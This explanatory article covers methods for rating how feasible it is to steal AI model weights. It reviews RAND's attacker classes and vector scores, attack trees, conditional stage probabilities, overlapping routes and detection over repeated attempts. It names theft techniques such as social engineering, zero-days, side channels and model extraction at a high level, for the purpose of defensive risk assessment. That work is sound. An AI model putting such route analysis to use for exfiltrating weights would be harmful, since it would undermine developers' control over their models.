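# Rating routes for stealing AI model weights: stage-by-stage estimates or one overall judgment

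## What is being rated, and what are the two ways to rate it?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns from large amounts of data during training. The biggest models have billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers such as Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. Customers send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls, and they receive only its answers. Weight theft means obtaining a copy of the weights without the developer's permission.

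Security reports for AI developers rate how feasible it is for attackers of different strength to steal model weights. Experts can give one overall judgment of a complete route to the weights, or they can estimate each stage of the route separately and combine the estimates mathematically.

### Why theft matters and why experts have to judge it

A model's weights contain the result of nearly everything its developer spent on it. RAND (2024), a report by an American research organisation on securing model weights, rates 38 kinds of attack. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that but, by RAND's account, still needs computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights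 and which the thief might infer from them. These prices are for models that are now old, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one.

The developer also loses control over how the model is used. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once a user has the weights. He was speaking of weights that developers publish on purpose, but a thief would hold the same kind of file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that a stolen weight file gives immediate, deployable capability, while a stolen research idea is of little use to someone without the computing power and engineers to apply it. A letter on Chinese espionage from the Office of Senator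 Banks (2026) compares weight theft to taking a finished product and other thefts to taking a blueprint.

An insurer can estimate the probability of car theft by dividing the number of stolen cars by the number of cars, but no comparable data are available for model weights. RAND knows of one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the most capable, or two on a looser count, and cites press reports about a model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Few further cases have come to light since, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on a congressman's request that developers disclose attempted thefts. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs, but these don't count as weight theft because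 distillation produces an imitation without taking the original weights. The one or two known leaks provide at most the numerator for a theft rate, and nobody outside the companies and the attackers knows how many attempts failed.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (long, covert intrusions, often by states) go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that analyzing only detected operations would systematically underestimate the most advanced attacks. A rater cannot simply correct for this error, because its direction is known but its size is not. Defences and attackers' tools also change, so a frequency from 2023 would describe systems that no longer exist. Raters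 therefore have to rely on expert judgment and decide how to put the question to the experts.

### The attackers

A rating means little until it names an attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations into five operational capacity classes, each defined by people, time, money and prior access:

- OC1, amateur attempts: one person with limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one broadly capable professional, several weeks and up to $10,000.
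- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access.
- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state.
- OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion.

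Each class includes the capacities of the classes below it. A class describes an operation rather than an organisation, so one intelligence agency can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. OC3 is hard to rate step by step because a single set of estimates cannot describe both a criminal gang, which starts outside the company with no access, and a disgruntled researcher, who may start with most of the access a thief needs.

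### Vectors, stages and routes

An attack vector is one type of action that advances a theft, such as exploiting exposed credentials (for example, a password an employee left in a public file). A stage is one step that must succeed before the next can begin, such as privilege escalation, in which an intruder with few rights on a network gains more. A route is a complete path from no access to possession of the weights. For example, an intruder finds the exposed password, logs in, escalates privileges, reaches the system that stores the weights and copies them out.

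Experts can easily mean different things when they rate a vector, because a vector may cover a single stage or a whole route. Bribing a receptionist gets an attacker into the building, while bribing an engineer who can already copy the weights may be the entire theft. RAND's 38 vectors include both kinds, from placing a small device on the premises to a military takeover. RAND defines a vector as successful if it directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal the weights, even if other vectors are needed to complete the theft. A flaw that lets an attacker run code on a company device counts if the device brings the attacker closer to the weights, but not if it is a random device with no useful permissions.

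A vector can therefore have a high rating even if every route that uses it has a low one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that vectors are individual techniques and that a real campaign typically chains several, in sequence or in parallel. RAND likewise notes that assessing vectors in isolation leaves out, among other things, the ability to combine them creatively.

### The attack tree

Security analysts use a standard diagram, the attack tree, to show how steps and alternatives fit together. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, each of which can branch further. In his example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for a faulty installation. The goal is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Some lower branches are AND nodes, which fail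 if any part fails. To overhear the combination, for example, the burglar must listen in on the owner *and* get the owner to say it aloud.

The analyst then gives values to the lowest branches and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any of its branches is possible, and an AND node is possible only when all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches' costs. Schneier mentions that nodes could also carry a probability of success, but he gives no rule for combining probabilities.

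A small tree for weight theft, with two ways in, might look like this:

- Possess the weights (AND: all four steps, in this order)
  - Initial access (OR: either is enough)
    - Social engineering, meaning the deception of an employee
    - Exposed credentials
  - Privilege escalation
  - Reaching the storage that holds the weights
  - Exfiltration, meaning moving a copy out of the company's systems

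The tree has two routes, which differ in their first stage and share the other three. Exfiltration merits its own stage because the files are large. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and expects that size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

The burglar can meet the safe's two requirements in either order, but an intruder stealing weights begins each stage from wherever the previous one ended. Each stage should therefore be rated by its conditional probability, the chance that it succeeds given that all earlier stages have succeeded. A weakness of the drawing is that it shows privilege escalation only once, though its chance of success may differ between the two routes. An attacker who has deceived a senior engineer may need little further access, while one who has found the key to a minor service needs much more. A careful rater would give that box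 two numbers, one for each route.

### Two ways to rate a route

A holistic rating is one overall judgment of a whole route, for example one in which an OC3 criminal group begins with social engineering. The expert considers the group, the company's defences and the path, then states a probability or a point on a scale. The expert may well think about the parts of the route, but gives no separate estimates for them.

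For a stage-based rating, the same expert estimates four probabilities: that the group deceives an employee into giving it access, that it gains the rights it needs, that it reaches the storage, and that it gets the copy out. Each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. A calculation, in the simplest case multiplication, turns the four estimates into a rating for the route.

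Experts helped set RAND's own feasibility scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score is a single overall judgment, like a holistic rating, but it rates a vector, which is often only part of a route, so the scores don't fit either description exactly.

### Three kinds of splitting

"Breaking the problem down" can mean any of three procedures, and only the first is the stage-based method. The first splits a route into successive stages, all of which must happen for the theft to succeed. The second lists alternative routes, any one of which is enough. The third scores a single attack on several criteria, such as its cost and the skill it requires, and doesn't list events.

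Schneier's trees accommodate all three. AND nodes represent steps, OR nodes represent alternatives, and every node can carry several values, so an analyst can search for the cheapest attack that requires no special equipment. This flexibility is useful, but it also makes it easy to credit one procedure with another's successes.

An extra required stage can only lower the calculated chance of a route or leave it unchanged. An extra alternative can't lower the chance that some route succeeds and may raise it, so forgetting one can make the company look safer than it is. Schneier concedes that an analyst may always have forgotten an attack, and advises passing the tree to someone else for additions. An extra criterion has no effect until somebody decides how much it should count. The mental work differs as well. An experiment in which people judge a list of possible causes of a fault tests how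 well they list alternatives, and a study of assessors who mark job candidates on several qualities tests scoring on criteria. Participants in these studies don't estimate a chain of conditional probabilities, so a good result in either would be weak evidence that stage-based ratings of weight theft are any good.

### What "better" could mean

The most obvious standard is closeness to the truth, which for a route is the actual chance that an operation of a given class succeeds against given defences. Nobody can observe that chance directly, because an attempt either works or fails. So researchers can measure closeness only on substitutes, such as questions with known answers or exercises in which hired testers attack a system.

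Calibration, a related standard, is how closely the probabilities in a set of ratings match how often the events occur. Of all the routes that an expert rates at 10 per cent, about one in ten should succeed. An expert could achieve this by giving every route the average success rate, but those ratings would not help distinguish easy routes from hard ones.

Consistency between raters is much easier to measure than accuracy, because it doesn't require data on outcomes. If two qualified experts rate the same route for the same attacker and arrive at 2 and 40 per cent, at least one of them is badly wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because experts with the same training can make the same mistake.

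A rating may also be better because other people can check it. A reviewer can compare an estimate for exfiltration with the result of an exfiltration test, but can check a single overall figure only by testing the whole route.

Ratings can also be judged by how useful they are for choosing defences, which does not always depend on their accuracy. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe now costs $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person has become the cheapest attack. The owner could not have predicted this from an accurate figure for the safe as a whole. Estimates that are all somewhat too high, however, may still rank the defences correctly.

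The main argument for rating each stage separately is that each question is narrower and closer to what some specialist knows or can test, so an expert on storage systems does not have to guess about bribery. Readers can also see from the separate numbers where two raters disagree and which stage a new defence would affect.

The main argument for holistic ratings is that an expert judging the whole route can account for how its stages depend on one another. For instance, a group skilled enough to get in is probably skilled enough to get further, and an attacker who fails at one point will improvise. A single judgment also avoids the risk that modest errors in four or five estimates compound into a large one.

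## How have weight-theft ratings been made so far?

RAND's 2024 report contains 190 feasibility scores, one for each combination of its 38 attack vectors and five operational capacity classes. RAND did not derive any of them from stage-by-stage estimates. A 2026 RAND report applied the framework to research ideas instead of weights. Its scores also run from 1 to 5, but they are based on a different question.

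### How RAND collected the scores

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at companies that develop the most capable AI models, eight of them in security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The others were six government national security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, and two specialists in insider threats. In the informal opening interviews, RAND asked which attacks and defences mattered most and who else to talk to, changing the wording or skipping questions to suit the person. RAND's published list of questions for these interviews includes no request for a probability, and the scoring came in later rounds.

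RAND compiled its list of vectors mainly from the literature and experts' suggestions. It kept a vector if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to non-public cases. RAND drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by intermediate aim, but didn't arrange its vectors that way because it wanted to focus on weight theft and spare readers outside the security industry some terminology. That was sensible for a report meant partly for policymakers, but it means readers can't tell from the table which vectors come early in a theft and which come late.

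Experts first estimated feasibility on the scale from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue with one another in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This saved the experts time, but it makes it hard to tell how much support any one score has, because an unchallenged score may reflect wide agreement or just the opinion of the few people who first supplied it. Experts who saw a tentative score may also have given estimates closer to it than they would have without seeing it.

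The published scores are roughly averages, but RAND did not calculate them that way. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of the opinions it received. Another team could have chosen different scores for some cells from the same answers.

RAND also disregarded claims that existing evidence directly contradicted. It gives the example of an expert who calls a vector infeasible for a class of attacker that has already used it several times. This rule probably excludes mostly scores that are too low, because a documented attack can refute them, but it is hard to think of a record that would refute a score that is too high.

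### The scores

The note under RAND's table gives a probability band for each score. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, a 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, a 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. Eight of the 38 rows are enough to show the pattern:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
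| Exploitation of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

(A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. A side-channel attack infers secrets from a machine's physical traces, such as its electricity use or the sounds it makes. Model extraction means working out the weights from the model's answers to a large number of queries.)

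The bands are wide, and the bottom one covers the largest practical differences. A one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-six chance both score 1. At the other end, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5 for OC5, a top state operation, so a developer can't use the table to tell which of those 20 is the most dangerous at that level.

### What exactly does a score measure?

RAND gave the experts a set of definitions so that they would all answer the same question, and printed the definitions in a box next to the table. Each clause in the definitions affects how far anyone can use the scores to rate a route.

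Each score covers a single operation. RAND points out that if many operations of the same class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. For example, if ten independent operations each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. A vector that scores 1 may therefore still be a serious threat to a company with many attackers.

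The box defines the attacker as the one in its class most able to perform the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the note under the table, which refers to an arbitrary actor from the class. The difference matters most for OC3, which includes both gangs and insiders. If experts followed the box, the OC3 score for exploiting zero-days presumably applies to a skilled gang, while the score for direct physical access to sensitive systems (a 3) may apply to an employee who is already in the building. Someone who combined the two cells would be rating an attacker with both the gang's skills and the employee's access, which RAND's definition of OC3 doesn't include.

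RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with only the protections that are available everywhere. It equates these with its lowest security level, which includes multifactor authentication, basic security training for new employees and best-effort encryption of the weights. The scores are therefore not estimates for a leading AI developer, which may have much stronger defences. However, if a vector consists of overcoming a particular defence, RAND assumes that the target has that defence. For example, it assumes that the target has an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the internet) in the row on crossing into such networks, but not in most other rows. Scores in the same column can therefore apply to companies with different defences.

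An attack only has to directly advance the theft to count as a success, so a score of 5 for social engineering does not mean that an attacker who relies on it has more than an 80 per cent chance of getting the weights.

Each score estimates how likely it is that three conditions hold together: the weakness exists in the target, the attacker is able to exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so, given the costs and risks, if the theft requires it. RAND counts having the necessary infrastructure and being able to carry out prerequisite attacks as part of ability. The expert therefore makes one holistic judgment per cell, combining a technical fact about the company, the attacker's skill and resources, and the attacker's appetite for risk into a single number.

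A reader can't separate ability from willingness in that number. Military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5. States have armies, so these low scores probably reflect doubt that a state would use one against a company, but the table doesn't confirm this. A developer can lower an attacker's ability by building better defences, while willingness depends partly on how much the attacker wants the weights and on whether easier methods remain. If models become more valuable, the willingness part of every score could rise without any change in technology.

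The scores describe feasibility in 2024, when the ratings were made. RAND marked seven vectors that it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors.

### Why the scores cannot be multiplied along a route

Because of the clause on prerequisites, a reader can't validly rate a route by treating the rows of RAND's table as stage estimates and multiplying the middle values of their bands.

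An OC2 attacker might deceive an employee to get in and then expand that access. Social engineering scores 4, with a midpoint of 70 per cent, and expanding illegitimate access scores 3, with a midpoint of 50 per cent. Multiplying the midpoints gives 35 per cent. But an attacker must get in before expanding access, and the expert may have included the chance of getting in when giving the second score. If so, 50 per cent is already the chance of completing both steps, and multiplying by 70 per cent counts the break-in twice. In that case, if social engineering is the only way in, the stage-based rating needs the probability of expanding access once the attacker is in, which is 50 divided by 70, or about 71 per cent.

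The error grows with the length of the route. Suppose a route has four stages, each with a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing the route is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24 per cent. An expert who includes the earlier stages in every rating would rate the stages at 70, 49, 34 and 24 per cent, so the last rating is already the answer for the whole route. Multiplying all four ratings would count the first stage four times, the second three times and the third twice, giving 3 per cent and making the company look about eight times safer than it is.

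Doubt about an agency's willingness causes the same problem. If the experts think there is an 80 per cent chance that an agency is willing to run the operation, and they include that doubt in each of four scores, multiplying the scores reduces the 80 per cent to 41 per cent. Yet an agency willing to begin is probably willing to continue, at least until a step becomes much riskier than the ones before it.

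A user of the table can't divide the prerequisites back out, because it isn't clear how each expert understood them. RAND's wording refers to being *able* to perform the earlier attacks. One expert may have taken this to mean the full chance that those attacks succeed, another may have asked only whether the attacker has the right tools, and a third may have assumed the earlier steps had already succeeded. The scores don't show which interpretation the experts used. Expanding illegitimate access scores no higher than social engineering for any class, which could be because the experts included the chance of breaking in or because expanding access is harder.

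Another obstacle is that some of the vectors are single stages and others are whole routes. Expanding illegitimate access is plainly a stage, while RAND says the abuse of stolen credentials can be either the full attack or a stepping stone. Side-channel attacks and model extraction have identical scores for all five classes, but the scores mean different things. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak the full weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and the channel is so slow. The attack is useful mainly for capturing something small, such as the key that decrypts the weights, and the attacker must still obtain the encrypted file. Successful model extraction gives the attacker the weights, so it is nearly a whole route.

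A rating also depends on what counts as success. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to extract the embedding matrices, a small part of the weights, from several OpenAI models. It leaves open whether a portion of the weights would be useful to a thief. An expert who counts partial extraction as progress towards theft should give a higher score than one who is rating theft of the complete weights.

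RAND made no error here, because it never multiplied the scores and acknowledges that they leave out combinations of vectors. Including the prerequisites makes sense for RAND's purpose, which was to decide which attackers a company must defend each weakness against, because a defence deep inside the network matters little against an attacker who will never get that far. The scores become misleading only when someone uses them in a calculation that requires conditional probabilities. The next section gives the rules for that calculation.

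### What depends on a score

RAND used the scores to help decide what developers should do. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the operational capacity (OC) class with the same number. A measure against an attack vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching class scores above 1 for that vector. For example, side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, so SL4 requires a company to protect its weight storage against the simplest of these attacks. SL5 adds more advanced protection.

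The line between 1 and 2 therefore matters much more than any other on the scale. Moving a score from 1 to 2 can change the level at which a defence becomes necessary, while moving it from 3 to 4 doesn't. In 28 of the 38 rows of RAND's table, the first score above 1 is exactly 2, so if the experts had scored that cell a point lower, the rule would have put the defence in a higher level or, for military takeover, in none. RAND says that costs and effort rise significantly from level to level. Under this rule, a disagreement about whether an attack has an 18 or a 22 per cent chance of success can decide whether a company aiming for SL3 has to defend against it.

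The rule also treats a chance of up to 20 per cent as low enough to ignore at a given level, and RAND calls vectors with a score of 1 "likely infeasible" for the class in question. A one-in-six chance of losing a model falls under that limit, but few people would call it infeasible. Most of the experts who chose 1 may have had a much smaller chance in mind, but they could not express that on the scale.

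RAND writes that eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, but its table contains nine. The count may have left out military takeover, the only one of the nine that still scores 1 for OC4. The error doesn't affect the argument, but people do read and act on individual scores.

RAND combined the rule with judgments about how security measures interact and how much redundancy a company needs, and it revised the levels through repeated consultation with experts. Attackers' ability to combine vectors influenced the levels indirectly, through the experts' recommendations. The part of the security levels that most resembles a route is the requirement for independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND justifies the increase on the grounds that attackers at higher levels have more zero-days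 and novel methods, and doesn't derive it from the feasibility scores.

### Where the experts agreed

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their views varied relatively little on familiar digital attacks, such as running unauthorised code or compromising credentials, but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the harder ways of getting access to data or networks. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and large-scale access to zero-days. Most agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about the AI-specific attack vectors, and they were beginning to agree that insiders were a concern.

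This pattern follows the available evidence fairly closely. Security teams see the work of amateurs and criminals all the time, while few people have seen a top-priority state operation. RAND remarks that even some senior security experts don't know about certain tools of well-resourced states, or assume that they are infeasible. It also notes that people often judge feasibility by what an attack would cost, for instance $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. This could lead raters to underestimate states, because a state that has already built the capability and uses it repeatedly pays far less for each additional attack.

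The disagreement extends to the defences. Views converged on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but differed over details of SL3. At SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from believing that SL3's measures are enough against every attacker to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. These positions imply very different probabilities for the same route. No rating method would resolve the disagreement, but separate stage estimates might show where the positions differ.

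The published table doesn't show this spread. Each cell has one score, with no range or number of raters. Opinions on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, and its score for OC5 is 3. A 3 could come from experts who all think the chance is about even, or from a group in which some think it is nearly certain and others nearly impossible. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to spend money on a defence, because more research might resolve the disagreement in the second case but would help less in the first.

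### The 2026 report on algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. They list 44 vectors. Most come from the 2024 report, and six are new, including shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in passing) and the risk from former employees. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten asynchronously. Beforehand, they filled in a structured assessment of the attackers and five proposed security levels. The team held follow-up interviews, sorted the notes and transcripts by theme, and later collected comments on a draft.

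The experts answered yes or no on whether each vector was feasible and whether a company could mitigate it. The team combined these answers into scores on a scale from 1 to 5. It then calculated "gap scores", which compare the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences. The team used these to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The 2024 procedure did not make this comparison because all its scores assumed the same weakly defended company.

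Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they followed the 2024 methodology with adaptations, but switching to yes-or-no answers changes what a score can mean. The 2024 bands are probabilities of success, whereas a tally of yes-or-no answers measures how many experts agree that an attack is feasible. If all 20 experts put the chance of success at 55 per cent and considered that feasible, the attack would score 3 under the 2024 bands, but the unanimous yes would presumably convert to a 5. Each expert must also decide how likely an attack has to be before it counts as feasible, so two people who agree on the probability can answer differently.

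Experts can answer the simpler question quickly, which matters when a panel has to consider 44 vectors and five classes of attacker. Anyone can also check the result by recounting the votes, which isn't possible with a "center of mass". But a yes or no is even less suitable than a 2024 score as an input for a stage-based rating, because it contains no probability to multiply.

Scores from the two reports should also be compared with care. In the 2026 report, attacks through the software supply chain scored highly for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 table, attacks through outside code in a company's codebase scored only 1 for amateurs. Amateurs may have become more dangerous in the meantime, but the form of the question and the asset also differed. The 2026 scores are for stealing insights, which can leak from any programmer's laptop, while the 2024 scores are for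 stealing weights, which sit on guarded servers. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these differences explains the gap, so the 2026 figures shouldn't replace the 2024 ones in a rating of weight theft.

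## How do stage estimates combine into one rating?

A rater who has a conditional probability for each stage of a route can multiply them to rate the whole route. Getting experts to state the right probabilities is harder, as is allowing for attackers who have several routes and can try each more than once.

### The chain rule

Let S1 stand for success at initial access, S2 for privilege escalation, S3 for reaching the storage and S4 for exfiltration. The expression P(S2 | S1) means the probability of S2 given that S1 has happened. The chain rule of probability is then:

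P(route) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × P(S4 | S1, S2 and S3)

Multiplying the four stage probabilities gives the exact probability for the route, even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose an expert gives the probabilities as 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Out of 1,000 operations, 800 would get in, 560 would also gain the rights they need, 280 would reach the storage and 112 would leave with the weights. The rating for the route is 0.112, or about 11 per cent, which falls in the lowest of RAND's probability bands, although none of the four stages does.

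A rater can also use the rule to estimate how much a new defence would lower the rating. Lowering the chance of exfiltration from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the rating to 0.056. Lowering the chance of initial access by the same amount, from 0.8 to 0.6, reduces the rating only to 0.084. Both figures assume that the other three estimates stay the same, but they may change. For example, stronger protection against initial access keeps out less able attackers, so those who still get in may do better at the later stages.

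The list of stages has to cover every obstacle on the route exactly once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware attack using the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. It calls defence evasion (avoiding detection and blocking) essential but leaves it out as a separate factor, because the estimates for other steps already take it into account. Adding it would have counted the same obstacle twice and made the attack look harder than it is. If an obstacle is missing from every estimate, the attack looks easier than it is.

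### Why each estimate must assume earlier success

An expert who is asked only how likely an attacker is to escalate privileges at a certain kind of company will probably think of all such companies. But the probability used in the chain rule is for companies where the attacker has already got in. The two probabilities can differ a lot, even if success at one stage does nothing to make the next one easier.

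Suppose a target is equally likely to have weak or strong defences, and the rater doesn't know which. Each of the route's four stages succeeds with probability 0.9 against weak defences and 0.3 against strong ones, so the estimate for each stage alone is the average, 0.6. Multiplying the four stage estimates gives 0.13. But the whole route succeeds with probability 0.656 (0.9 to the fourth power) against weak defences and 0.008 against strong ones, which averages to 0.33. The product of the stage estimates is therefore too low by a factor of about two and a half.

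The naive product goes wrong because each success is evidence about the target. An attacker who has got through one stage is probably facing weak defences, and one who has got through three almost certainly is:

| Stage | Chance that the target is weak, given earlier success | Chance that this stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reaching the storage | 0.90 | 0.84 |
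| Exfiltration | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Multiplying the last column gives the correct 0.33. Uncertainty about the attacker works the same way. If a rater doesn't know whether a criminal group is skilled, the group's success at the first stage is a reason to raise the estimate for the second.

Dependence can also lower the later probabilities. A noisy break-in may alert the security team, in which case the attacker faces better defences than usual and multiplying the stand-alone estimates overstates the route's chance of success. Without information about how the stages depend on one another, stand-alone estimates hardly narrow the range of possible values for the whole route. If four stages each have a stand-alone probability of 0.6, the route's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

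Standard attack-tree calculations don't account for dependence between stages. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, multiply probabilities at AND nodes, but warn in a footnote that calculating probabilities up the tree this way is valid only if it contains no dependent actions. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Processing Multi-Parameter Attacktrees with Estimated Parameter Values*, also assume that the basic steps are independent and say this is usually roughly true in practice. That assumption is doubtful for weight theft, because the same attacker faces the same security team at every stage.

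A rater can estimate the route's chance of success separately for each kind of target and then average the results. In the example, this gives 66 per cent for a weak target and under 1 per cent for a strong one. The average of 33 per cent is the right rating for somebody who can't tell which kind the target is, but it is far from the figure for either kind. A company that can find out how good its defences are would learn much more from the two separate figures.

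The product of stage estimates can differ widely from a direct estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of the chance of completing the same full attack, in which an intruder takes over a company's network domain. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives 0.084. The estimate based on test results is 0.60, about seven times as high, for an attacker with an AI model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The paper doesn't resolve the disagreement, and it uses the test-based figure in its estimates of harm. The product could be lower because the stage estimates didn't account for success at earlier stages, or because they described a weaker attacker or a harder target. The two totals alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

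### Alternative routes

A company may be safe against each route and still be in danger from all of them together. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

If three independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. Kordy and colleagues use the version for two alternatives, P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). The subtraction is needed because the sum counts the cases where both succeed twice. In their worked example, an attacker can compromise a server in three ways, and every basic action has a probability of 0.4. The insider attack needs both a connection to the internal network and someone's credentials, so its probability is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Physically stealing the server has a probability of 0.4. The outside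 attack succeeds only if the attack itself works and the firewall fails, which gives 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The chance that at least one of the three works is 0.617.

Routes to the same weights are rarely independent, because they often share causes of failure. If the three routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how their outcomes are related. It is 0.1 if they always succeed or fail together, and 0.3 if no two can succeed together. The second case would arise if, for example, each route worked only against a different make of storage system and the company had just one of those makes.

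Routes for weight theft probably begin differently and end at the same place. Suppose three ways in each have a 0.5 chance of getting an attacker to the storage, independently of one another. The company's controls on outgoing data then have a 0.2 chance of stopping no attackers, and otherwise stop all of them. Each route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, as before. The chance that at least one way in works is 0.875, so the chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.875 × 0.2, or 0.175. Treating the routes as independent would give 0.271.

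When stages or routes share a weakness, multiplying the stage estimates understates the chance that a whole chain succeeds, while the formula for independent routes overstates the chance that at least one route succeeds. A rater who ignores this dependence can't count on the two errors to cancel, because whether they do depends on how many stages and routes there are.

The formula also assumes that the attacker tries every route and that failing on one doesn't reduce the chance of success on the others. An attacker who can make only one attempt will pick the route most likely to succeed, and the right figure is that route's probability. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga) treats the probability of the most likely attack and the total probability of success as separate quantities. In one of its examples, a thief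 can get a PIN by taking a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by a cryptographic attack in two parts, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.01. The notebook is the most likely attack, at 0.07, and the chance that at least one of the two attacks works is 0.079. The difference is small because the cryptographic attack is so unlikely to succeed, but for the three independent routes above, the two figures are 0.1 and 0.271.

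### Repeated attempts and detection

An attacker who fails to deceive one employee can write to another. If each try has a 0.3 chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Two raters who agree completely about the attacker and the defences may therefore give different estimates, 0.3 for a single try and 0.83 for the whole stage.

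Each attempt, even a failed one, also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) treats a defence as a delay, measured in attempts, because any defence that can fail will eventually do so. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker will fail (1 − p)/p times on average before succeeding, which is 2.3 times when p is 0.3 and 19 times when p is 0.05. A hard stage therefore stops most attempts and also gives the company more chances to discover the attacker, who has to try more often.

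Suppose each try has a 0.3 chance of success, each failure has a 0.2 chance of being detected, and detection ends the operation. The attacker reaches the second try only by failing the first and going unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. The chance of success within five tries is 0.3 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + 0.56⁴), or 0.64. Allowing unlimited tries raises it only to 0.68, because the operation has usually ended in success or detection by the fifth try.

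| Success per try | Detection per failure | Success within five tries | Success with no limit on tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The last two rows show why this matters most for patient state attackers. Both attackers face a stage at which 19 out of 20 tries fail. Persisting helps little when defenders notice one in five failures, but when they notice only one in 50, it can raise the attacker's chance of success from 5 per cent to 72 per cent. An OC5 operation can last for years and an OC1 operation only for days, so a rater who pictures a single try will underestimate OC5 much more than OC1.

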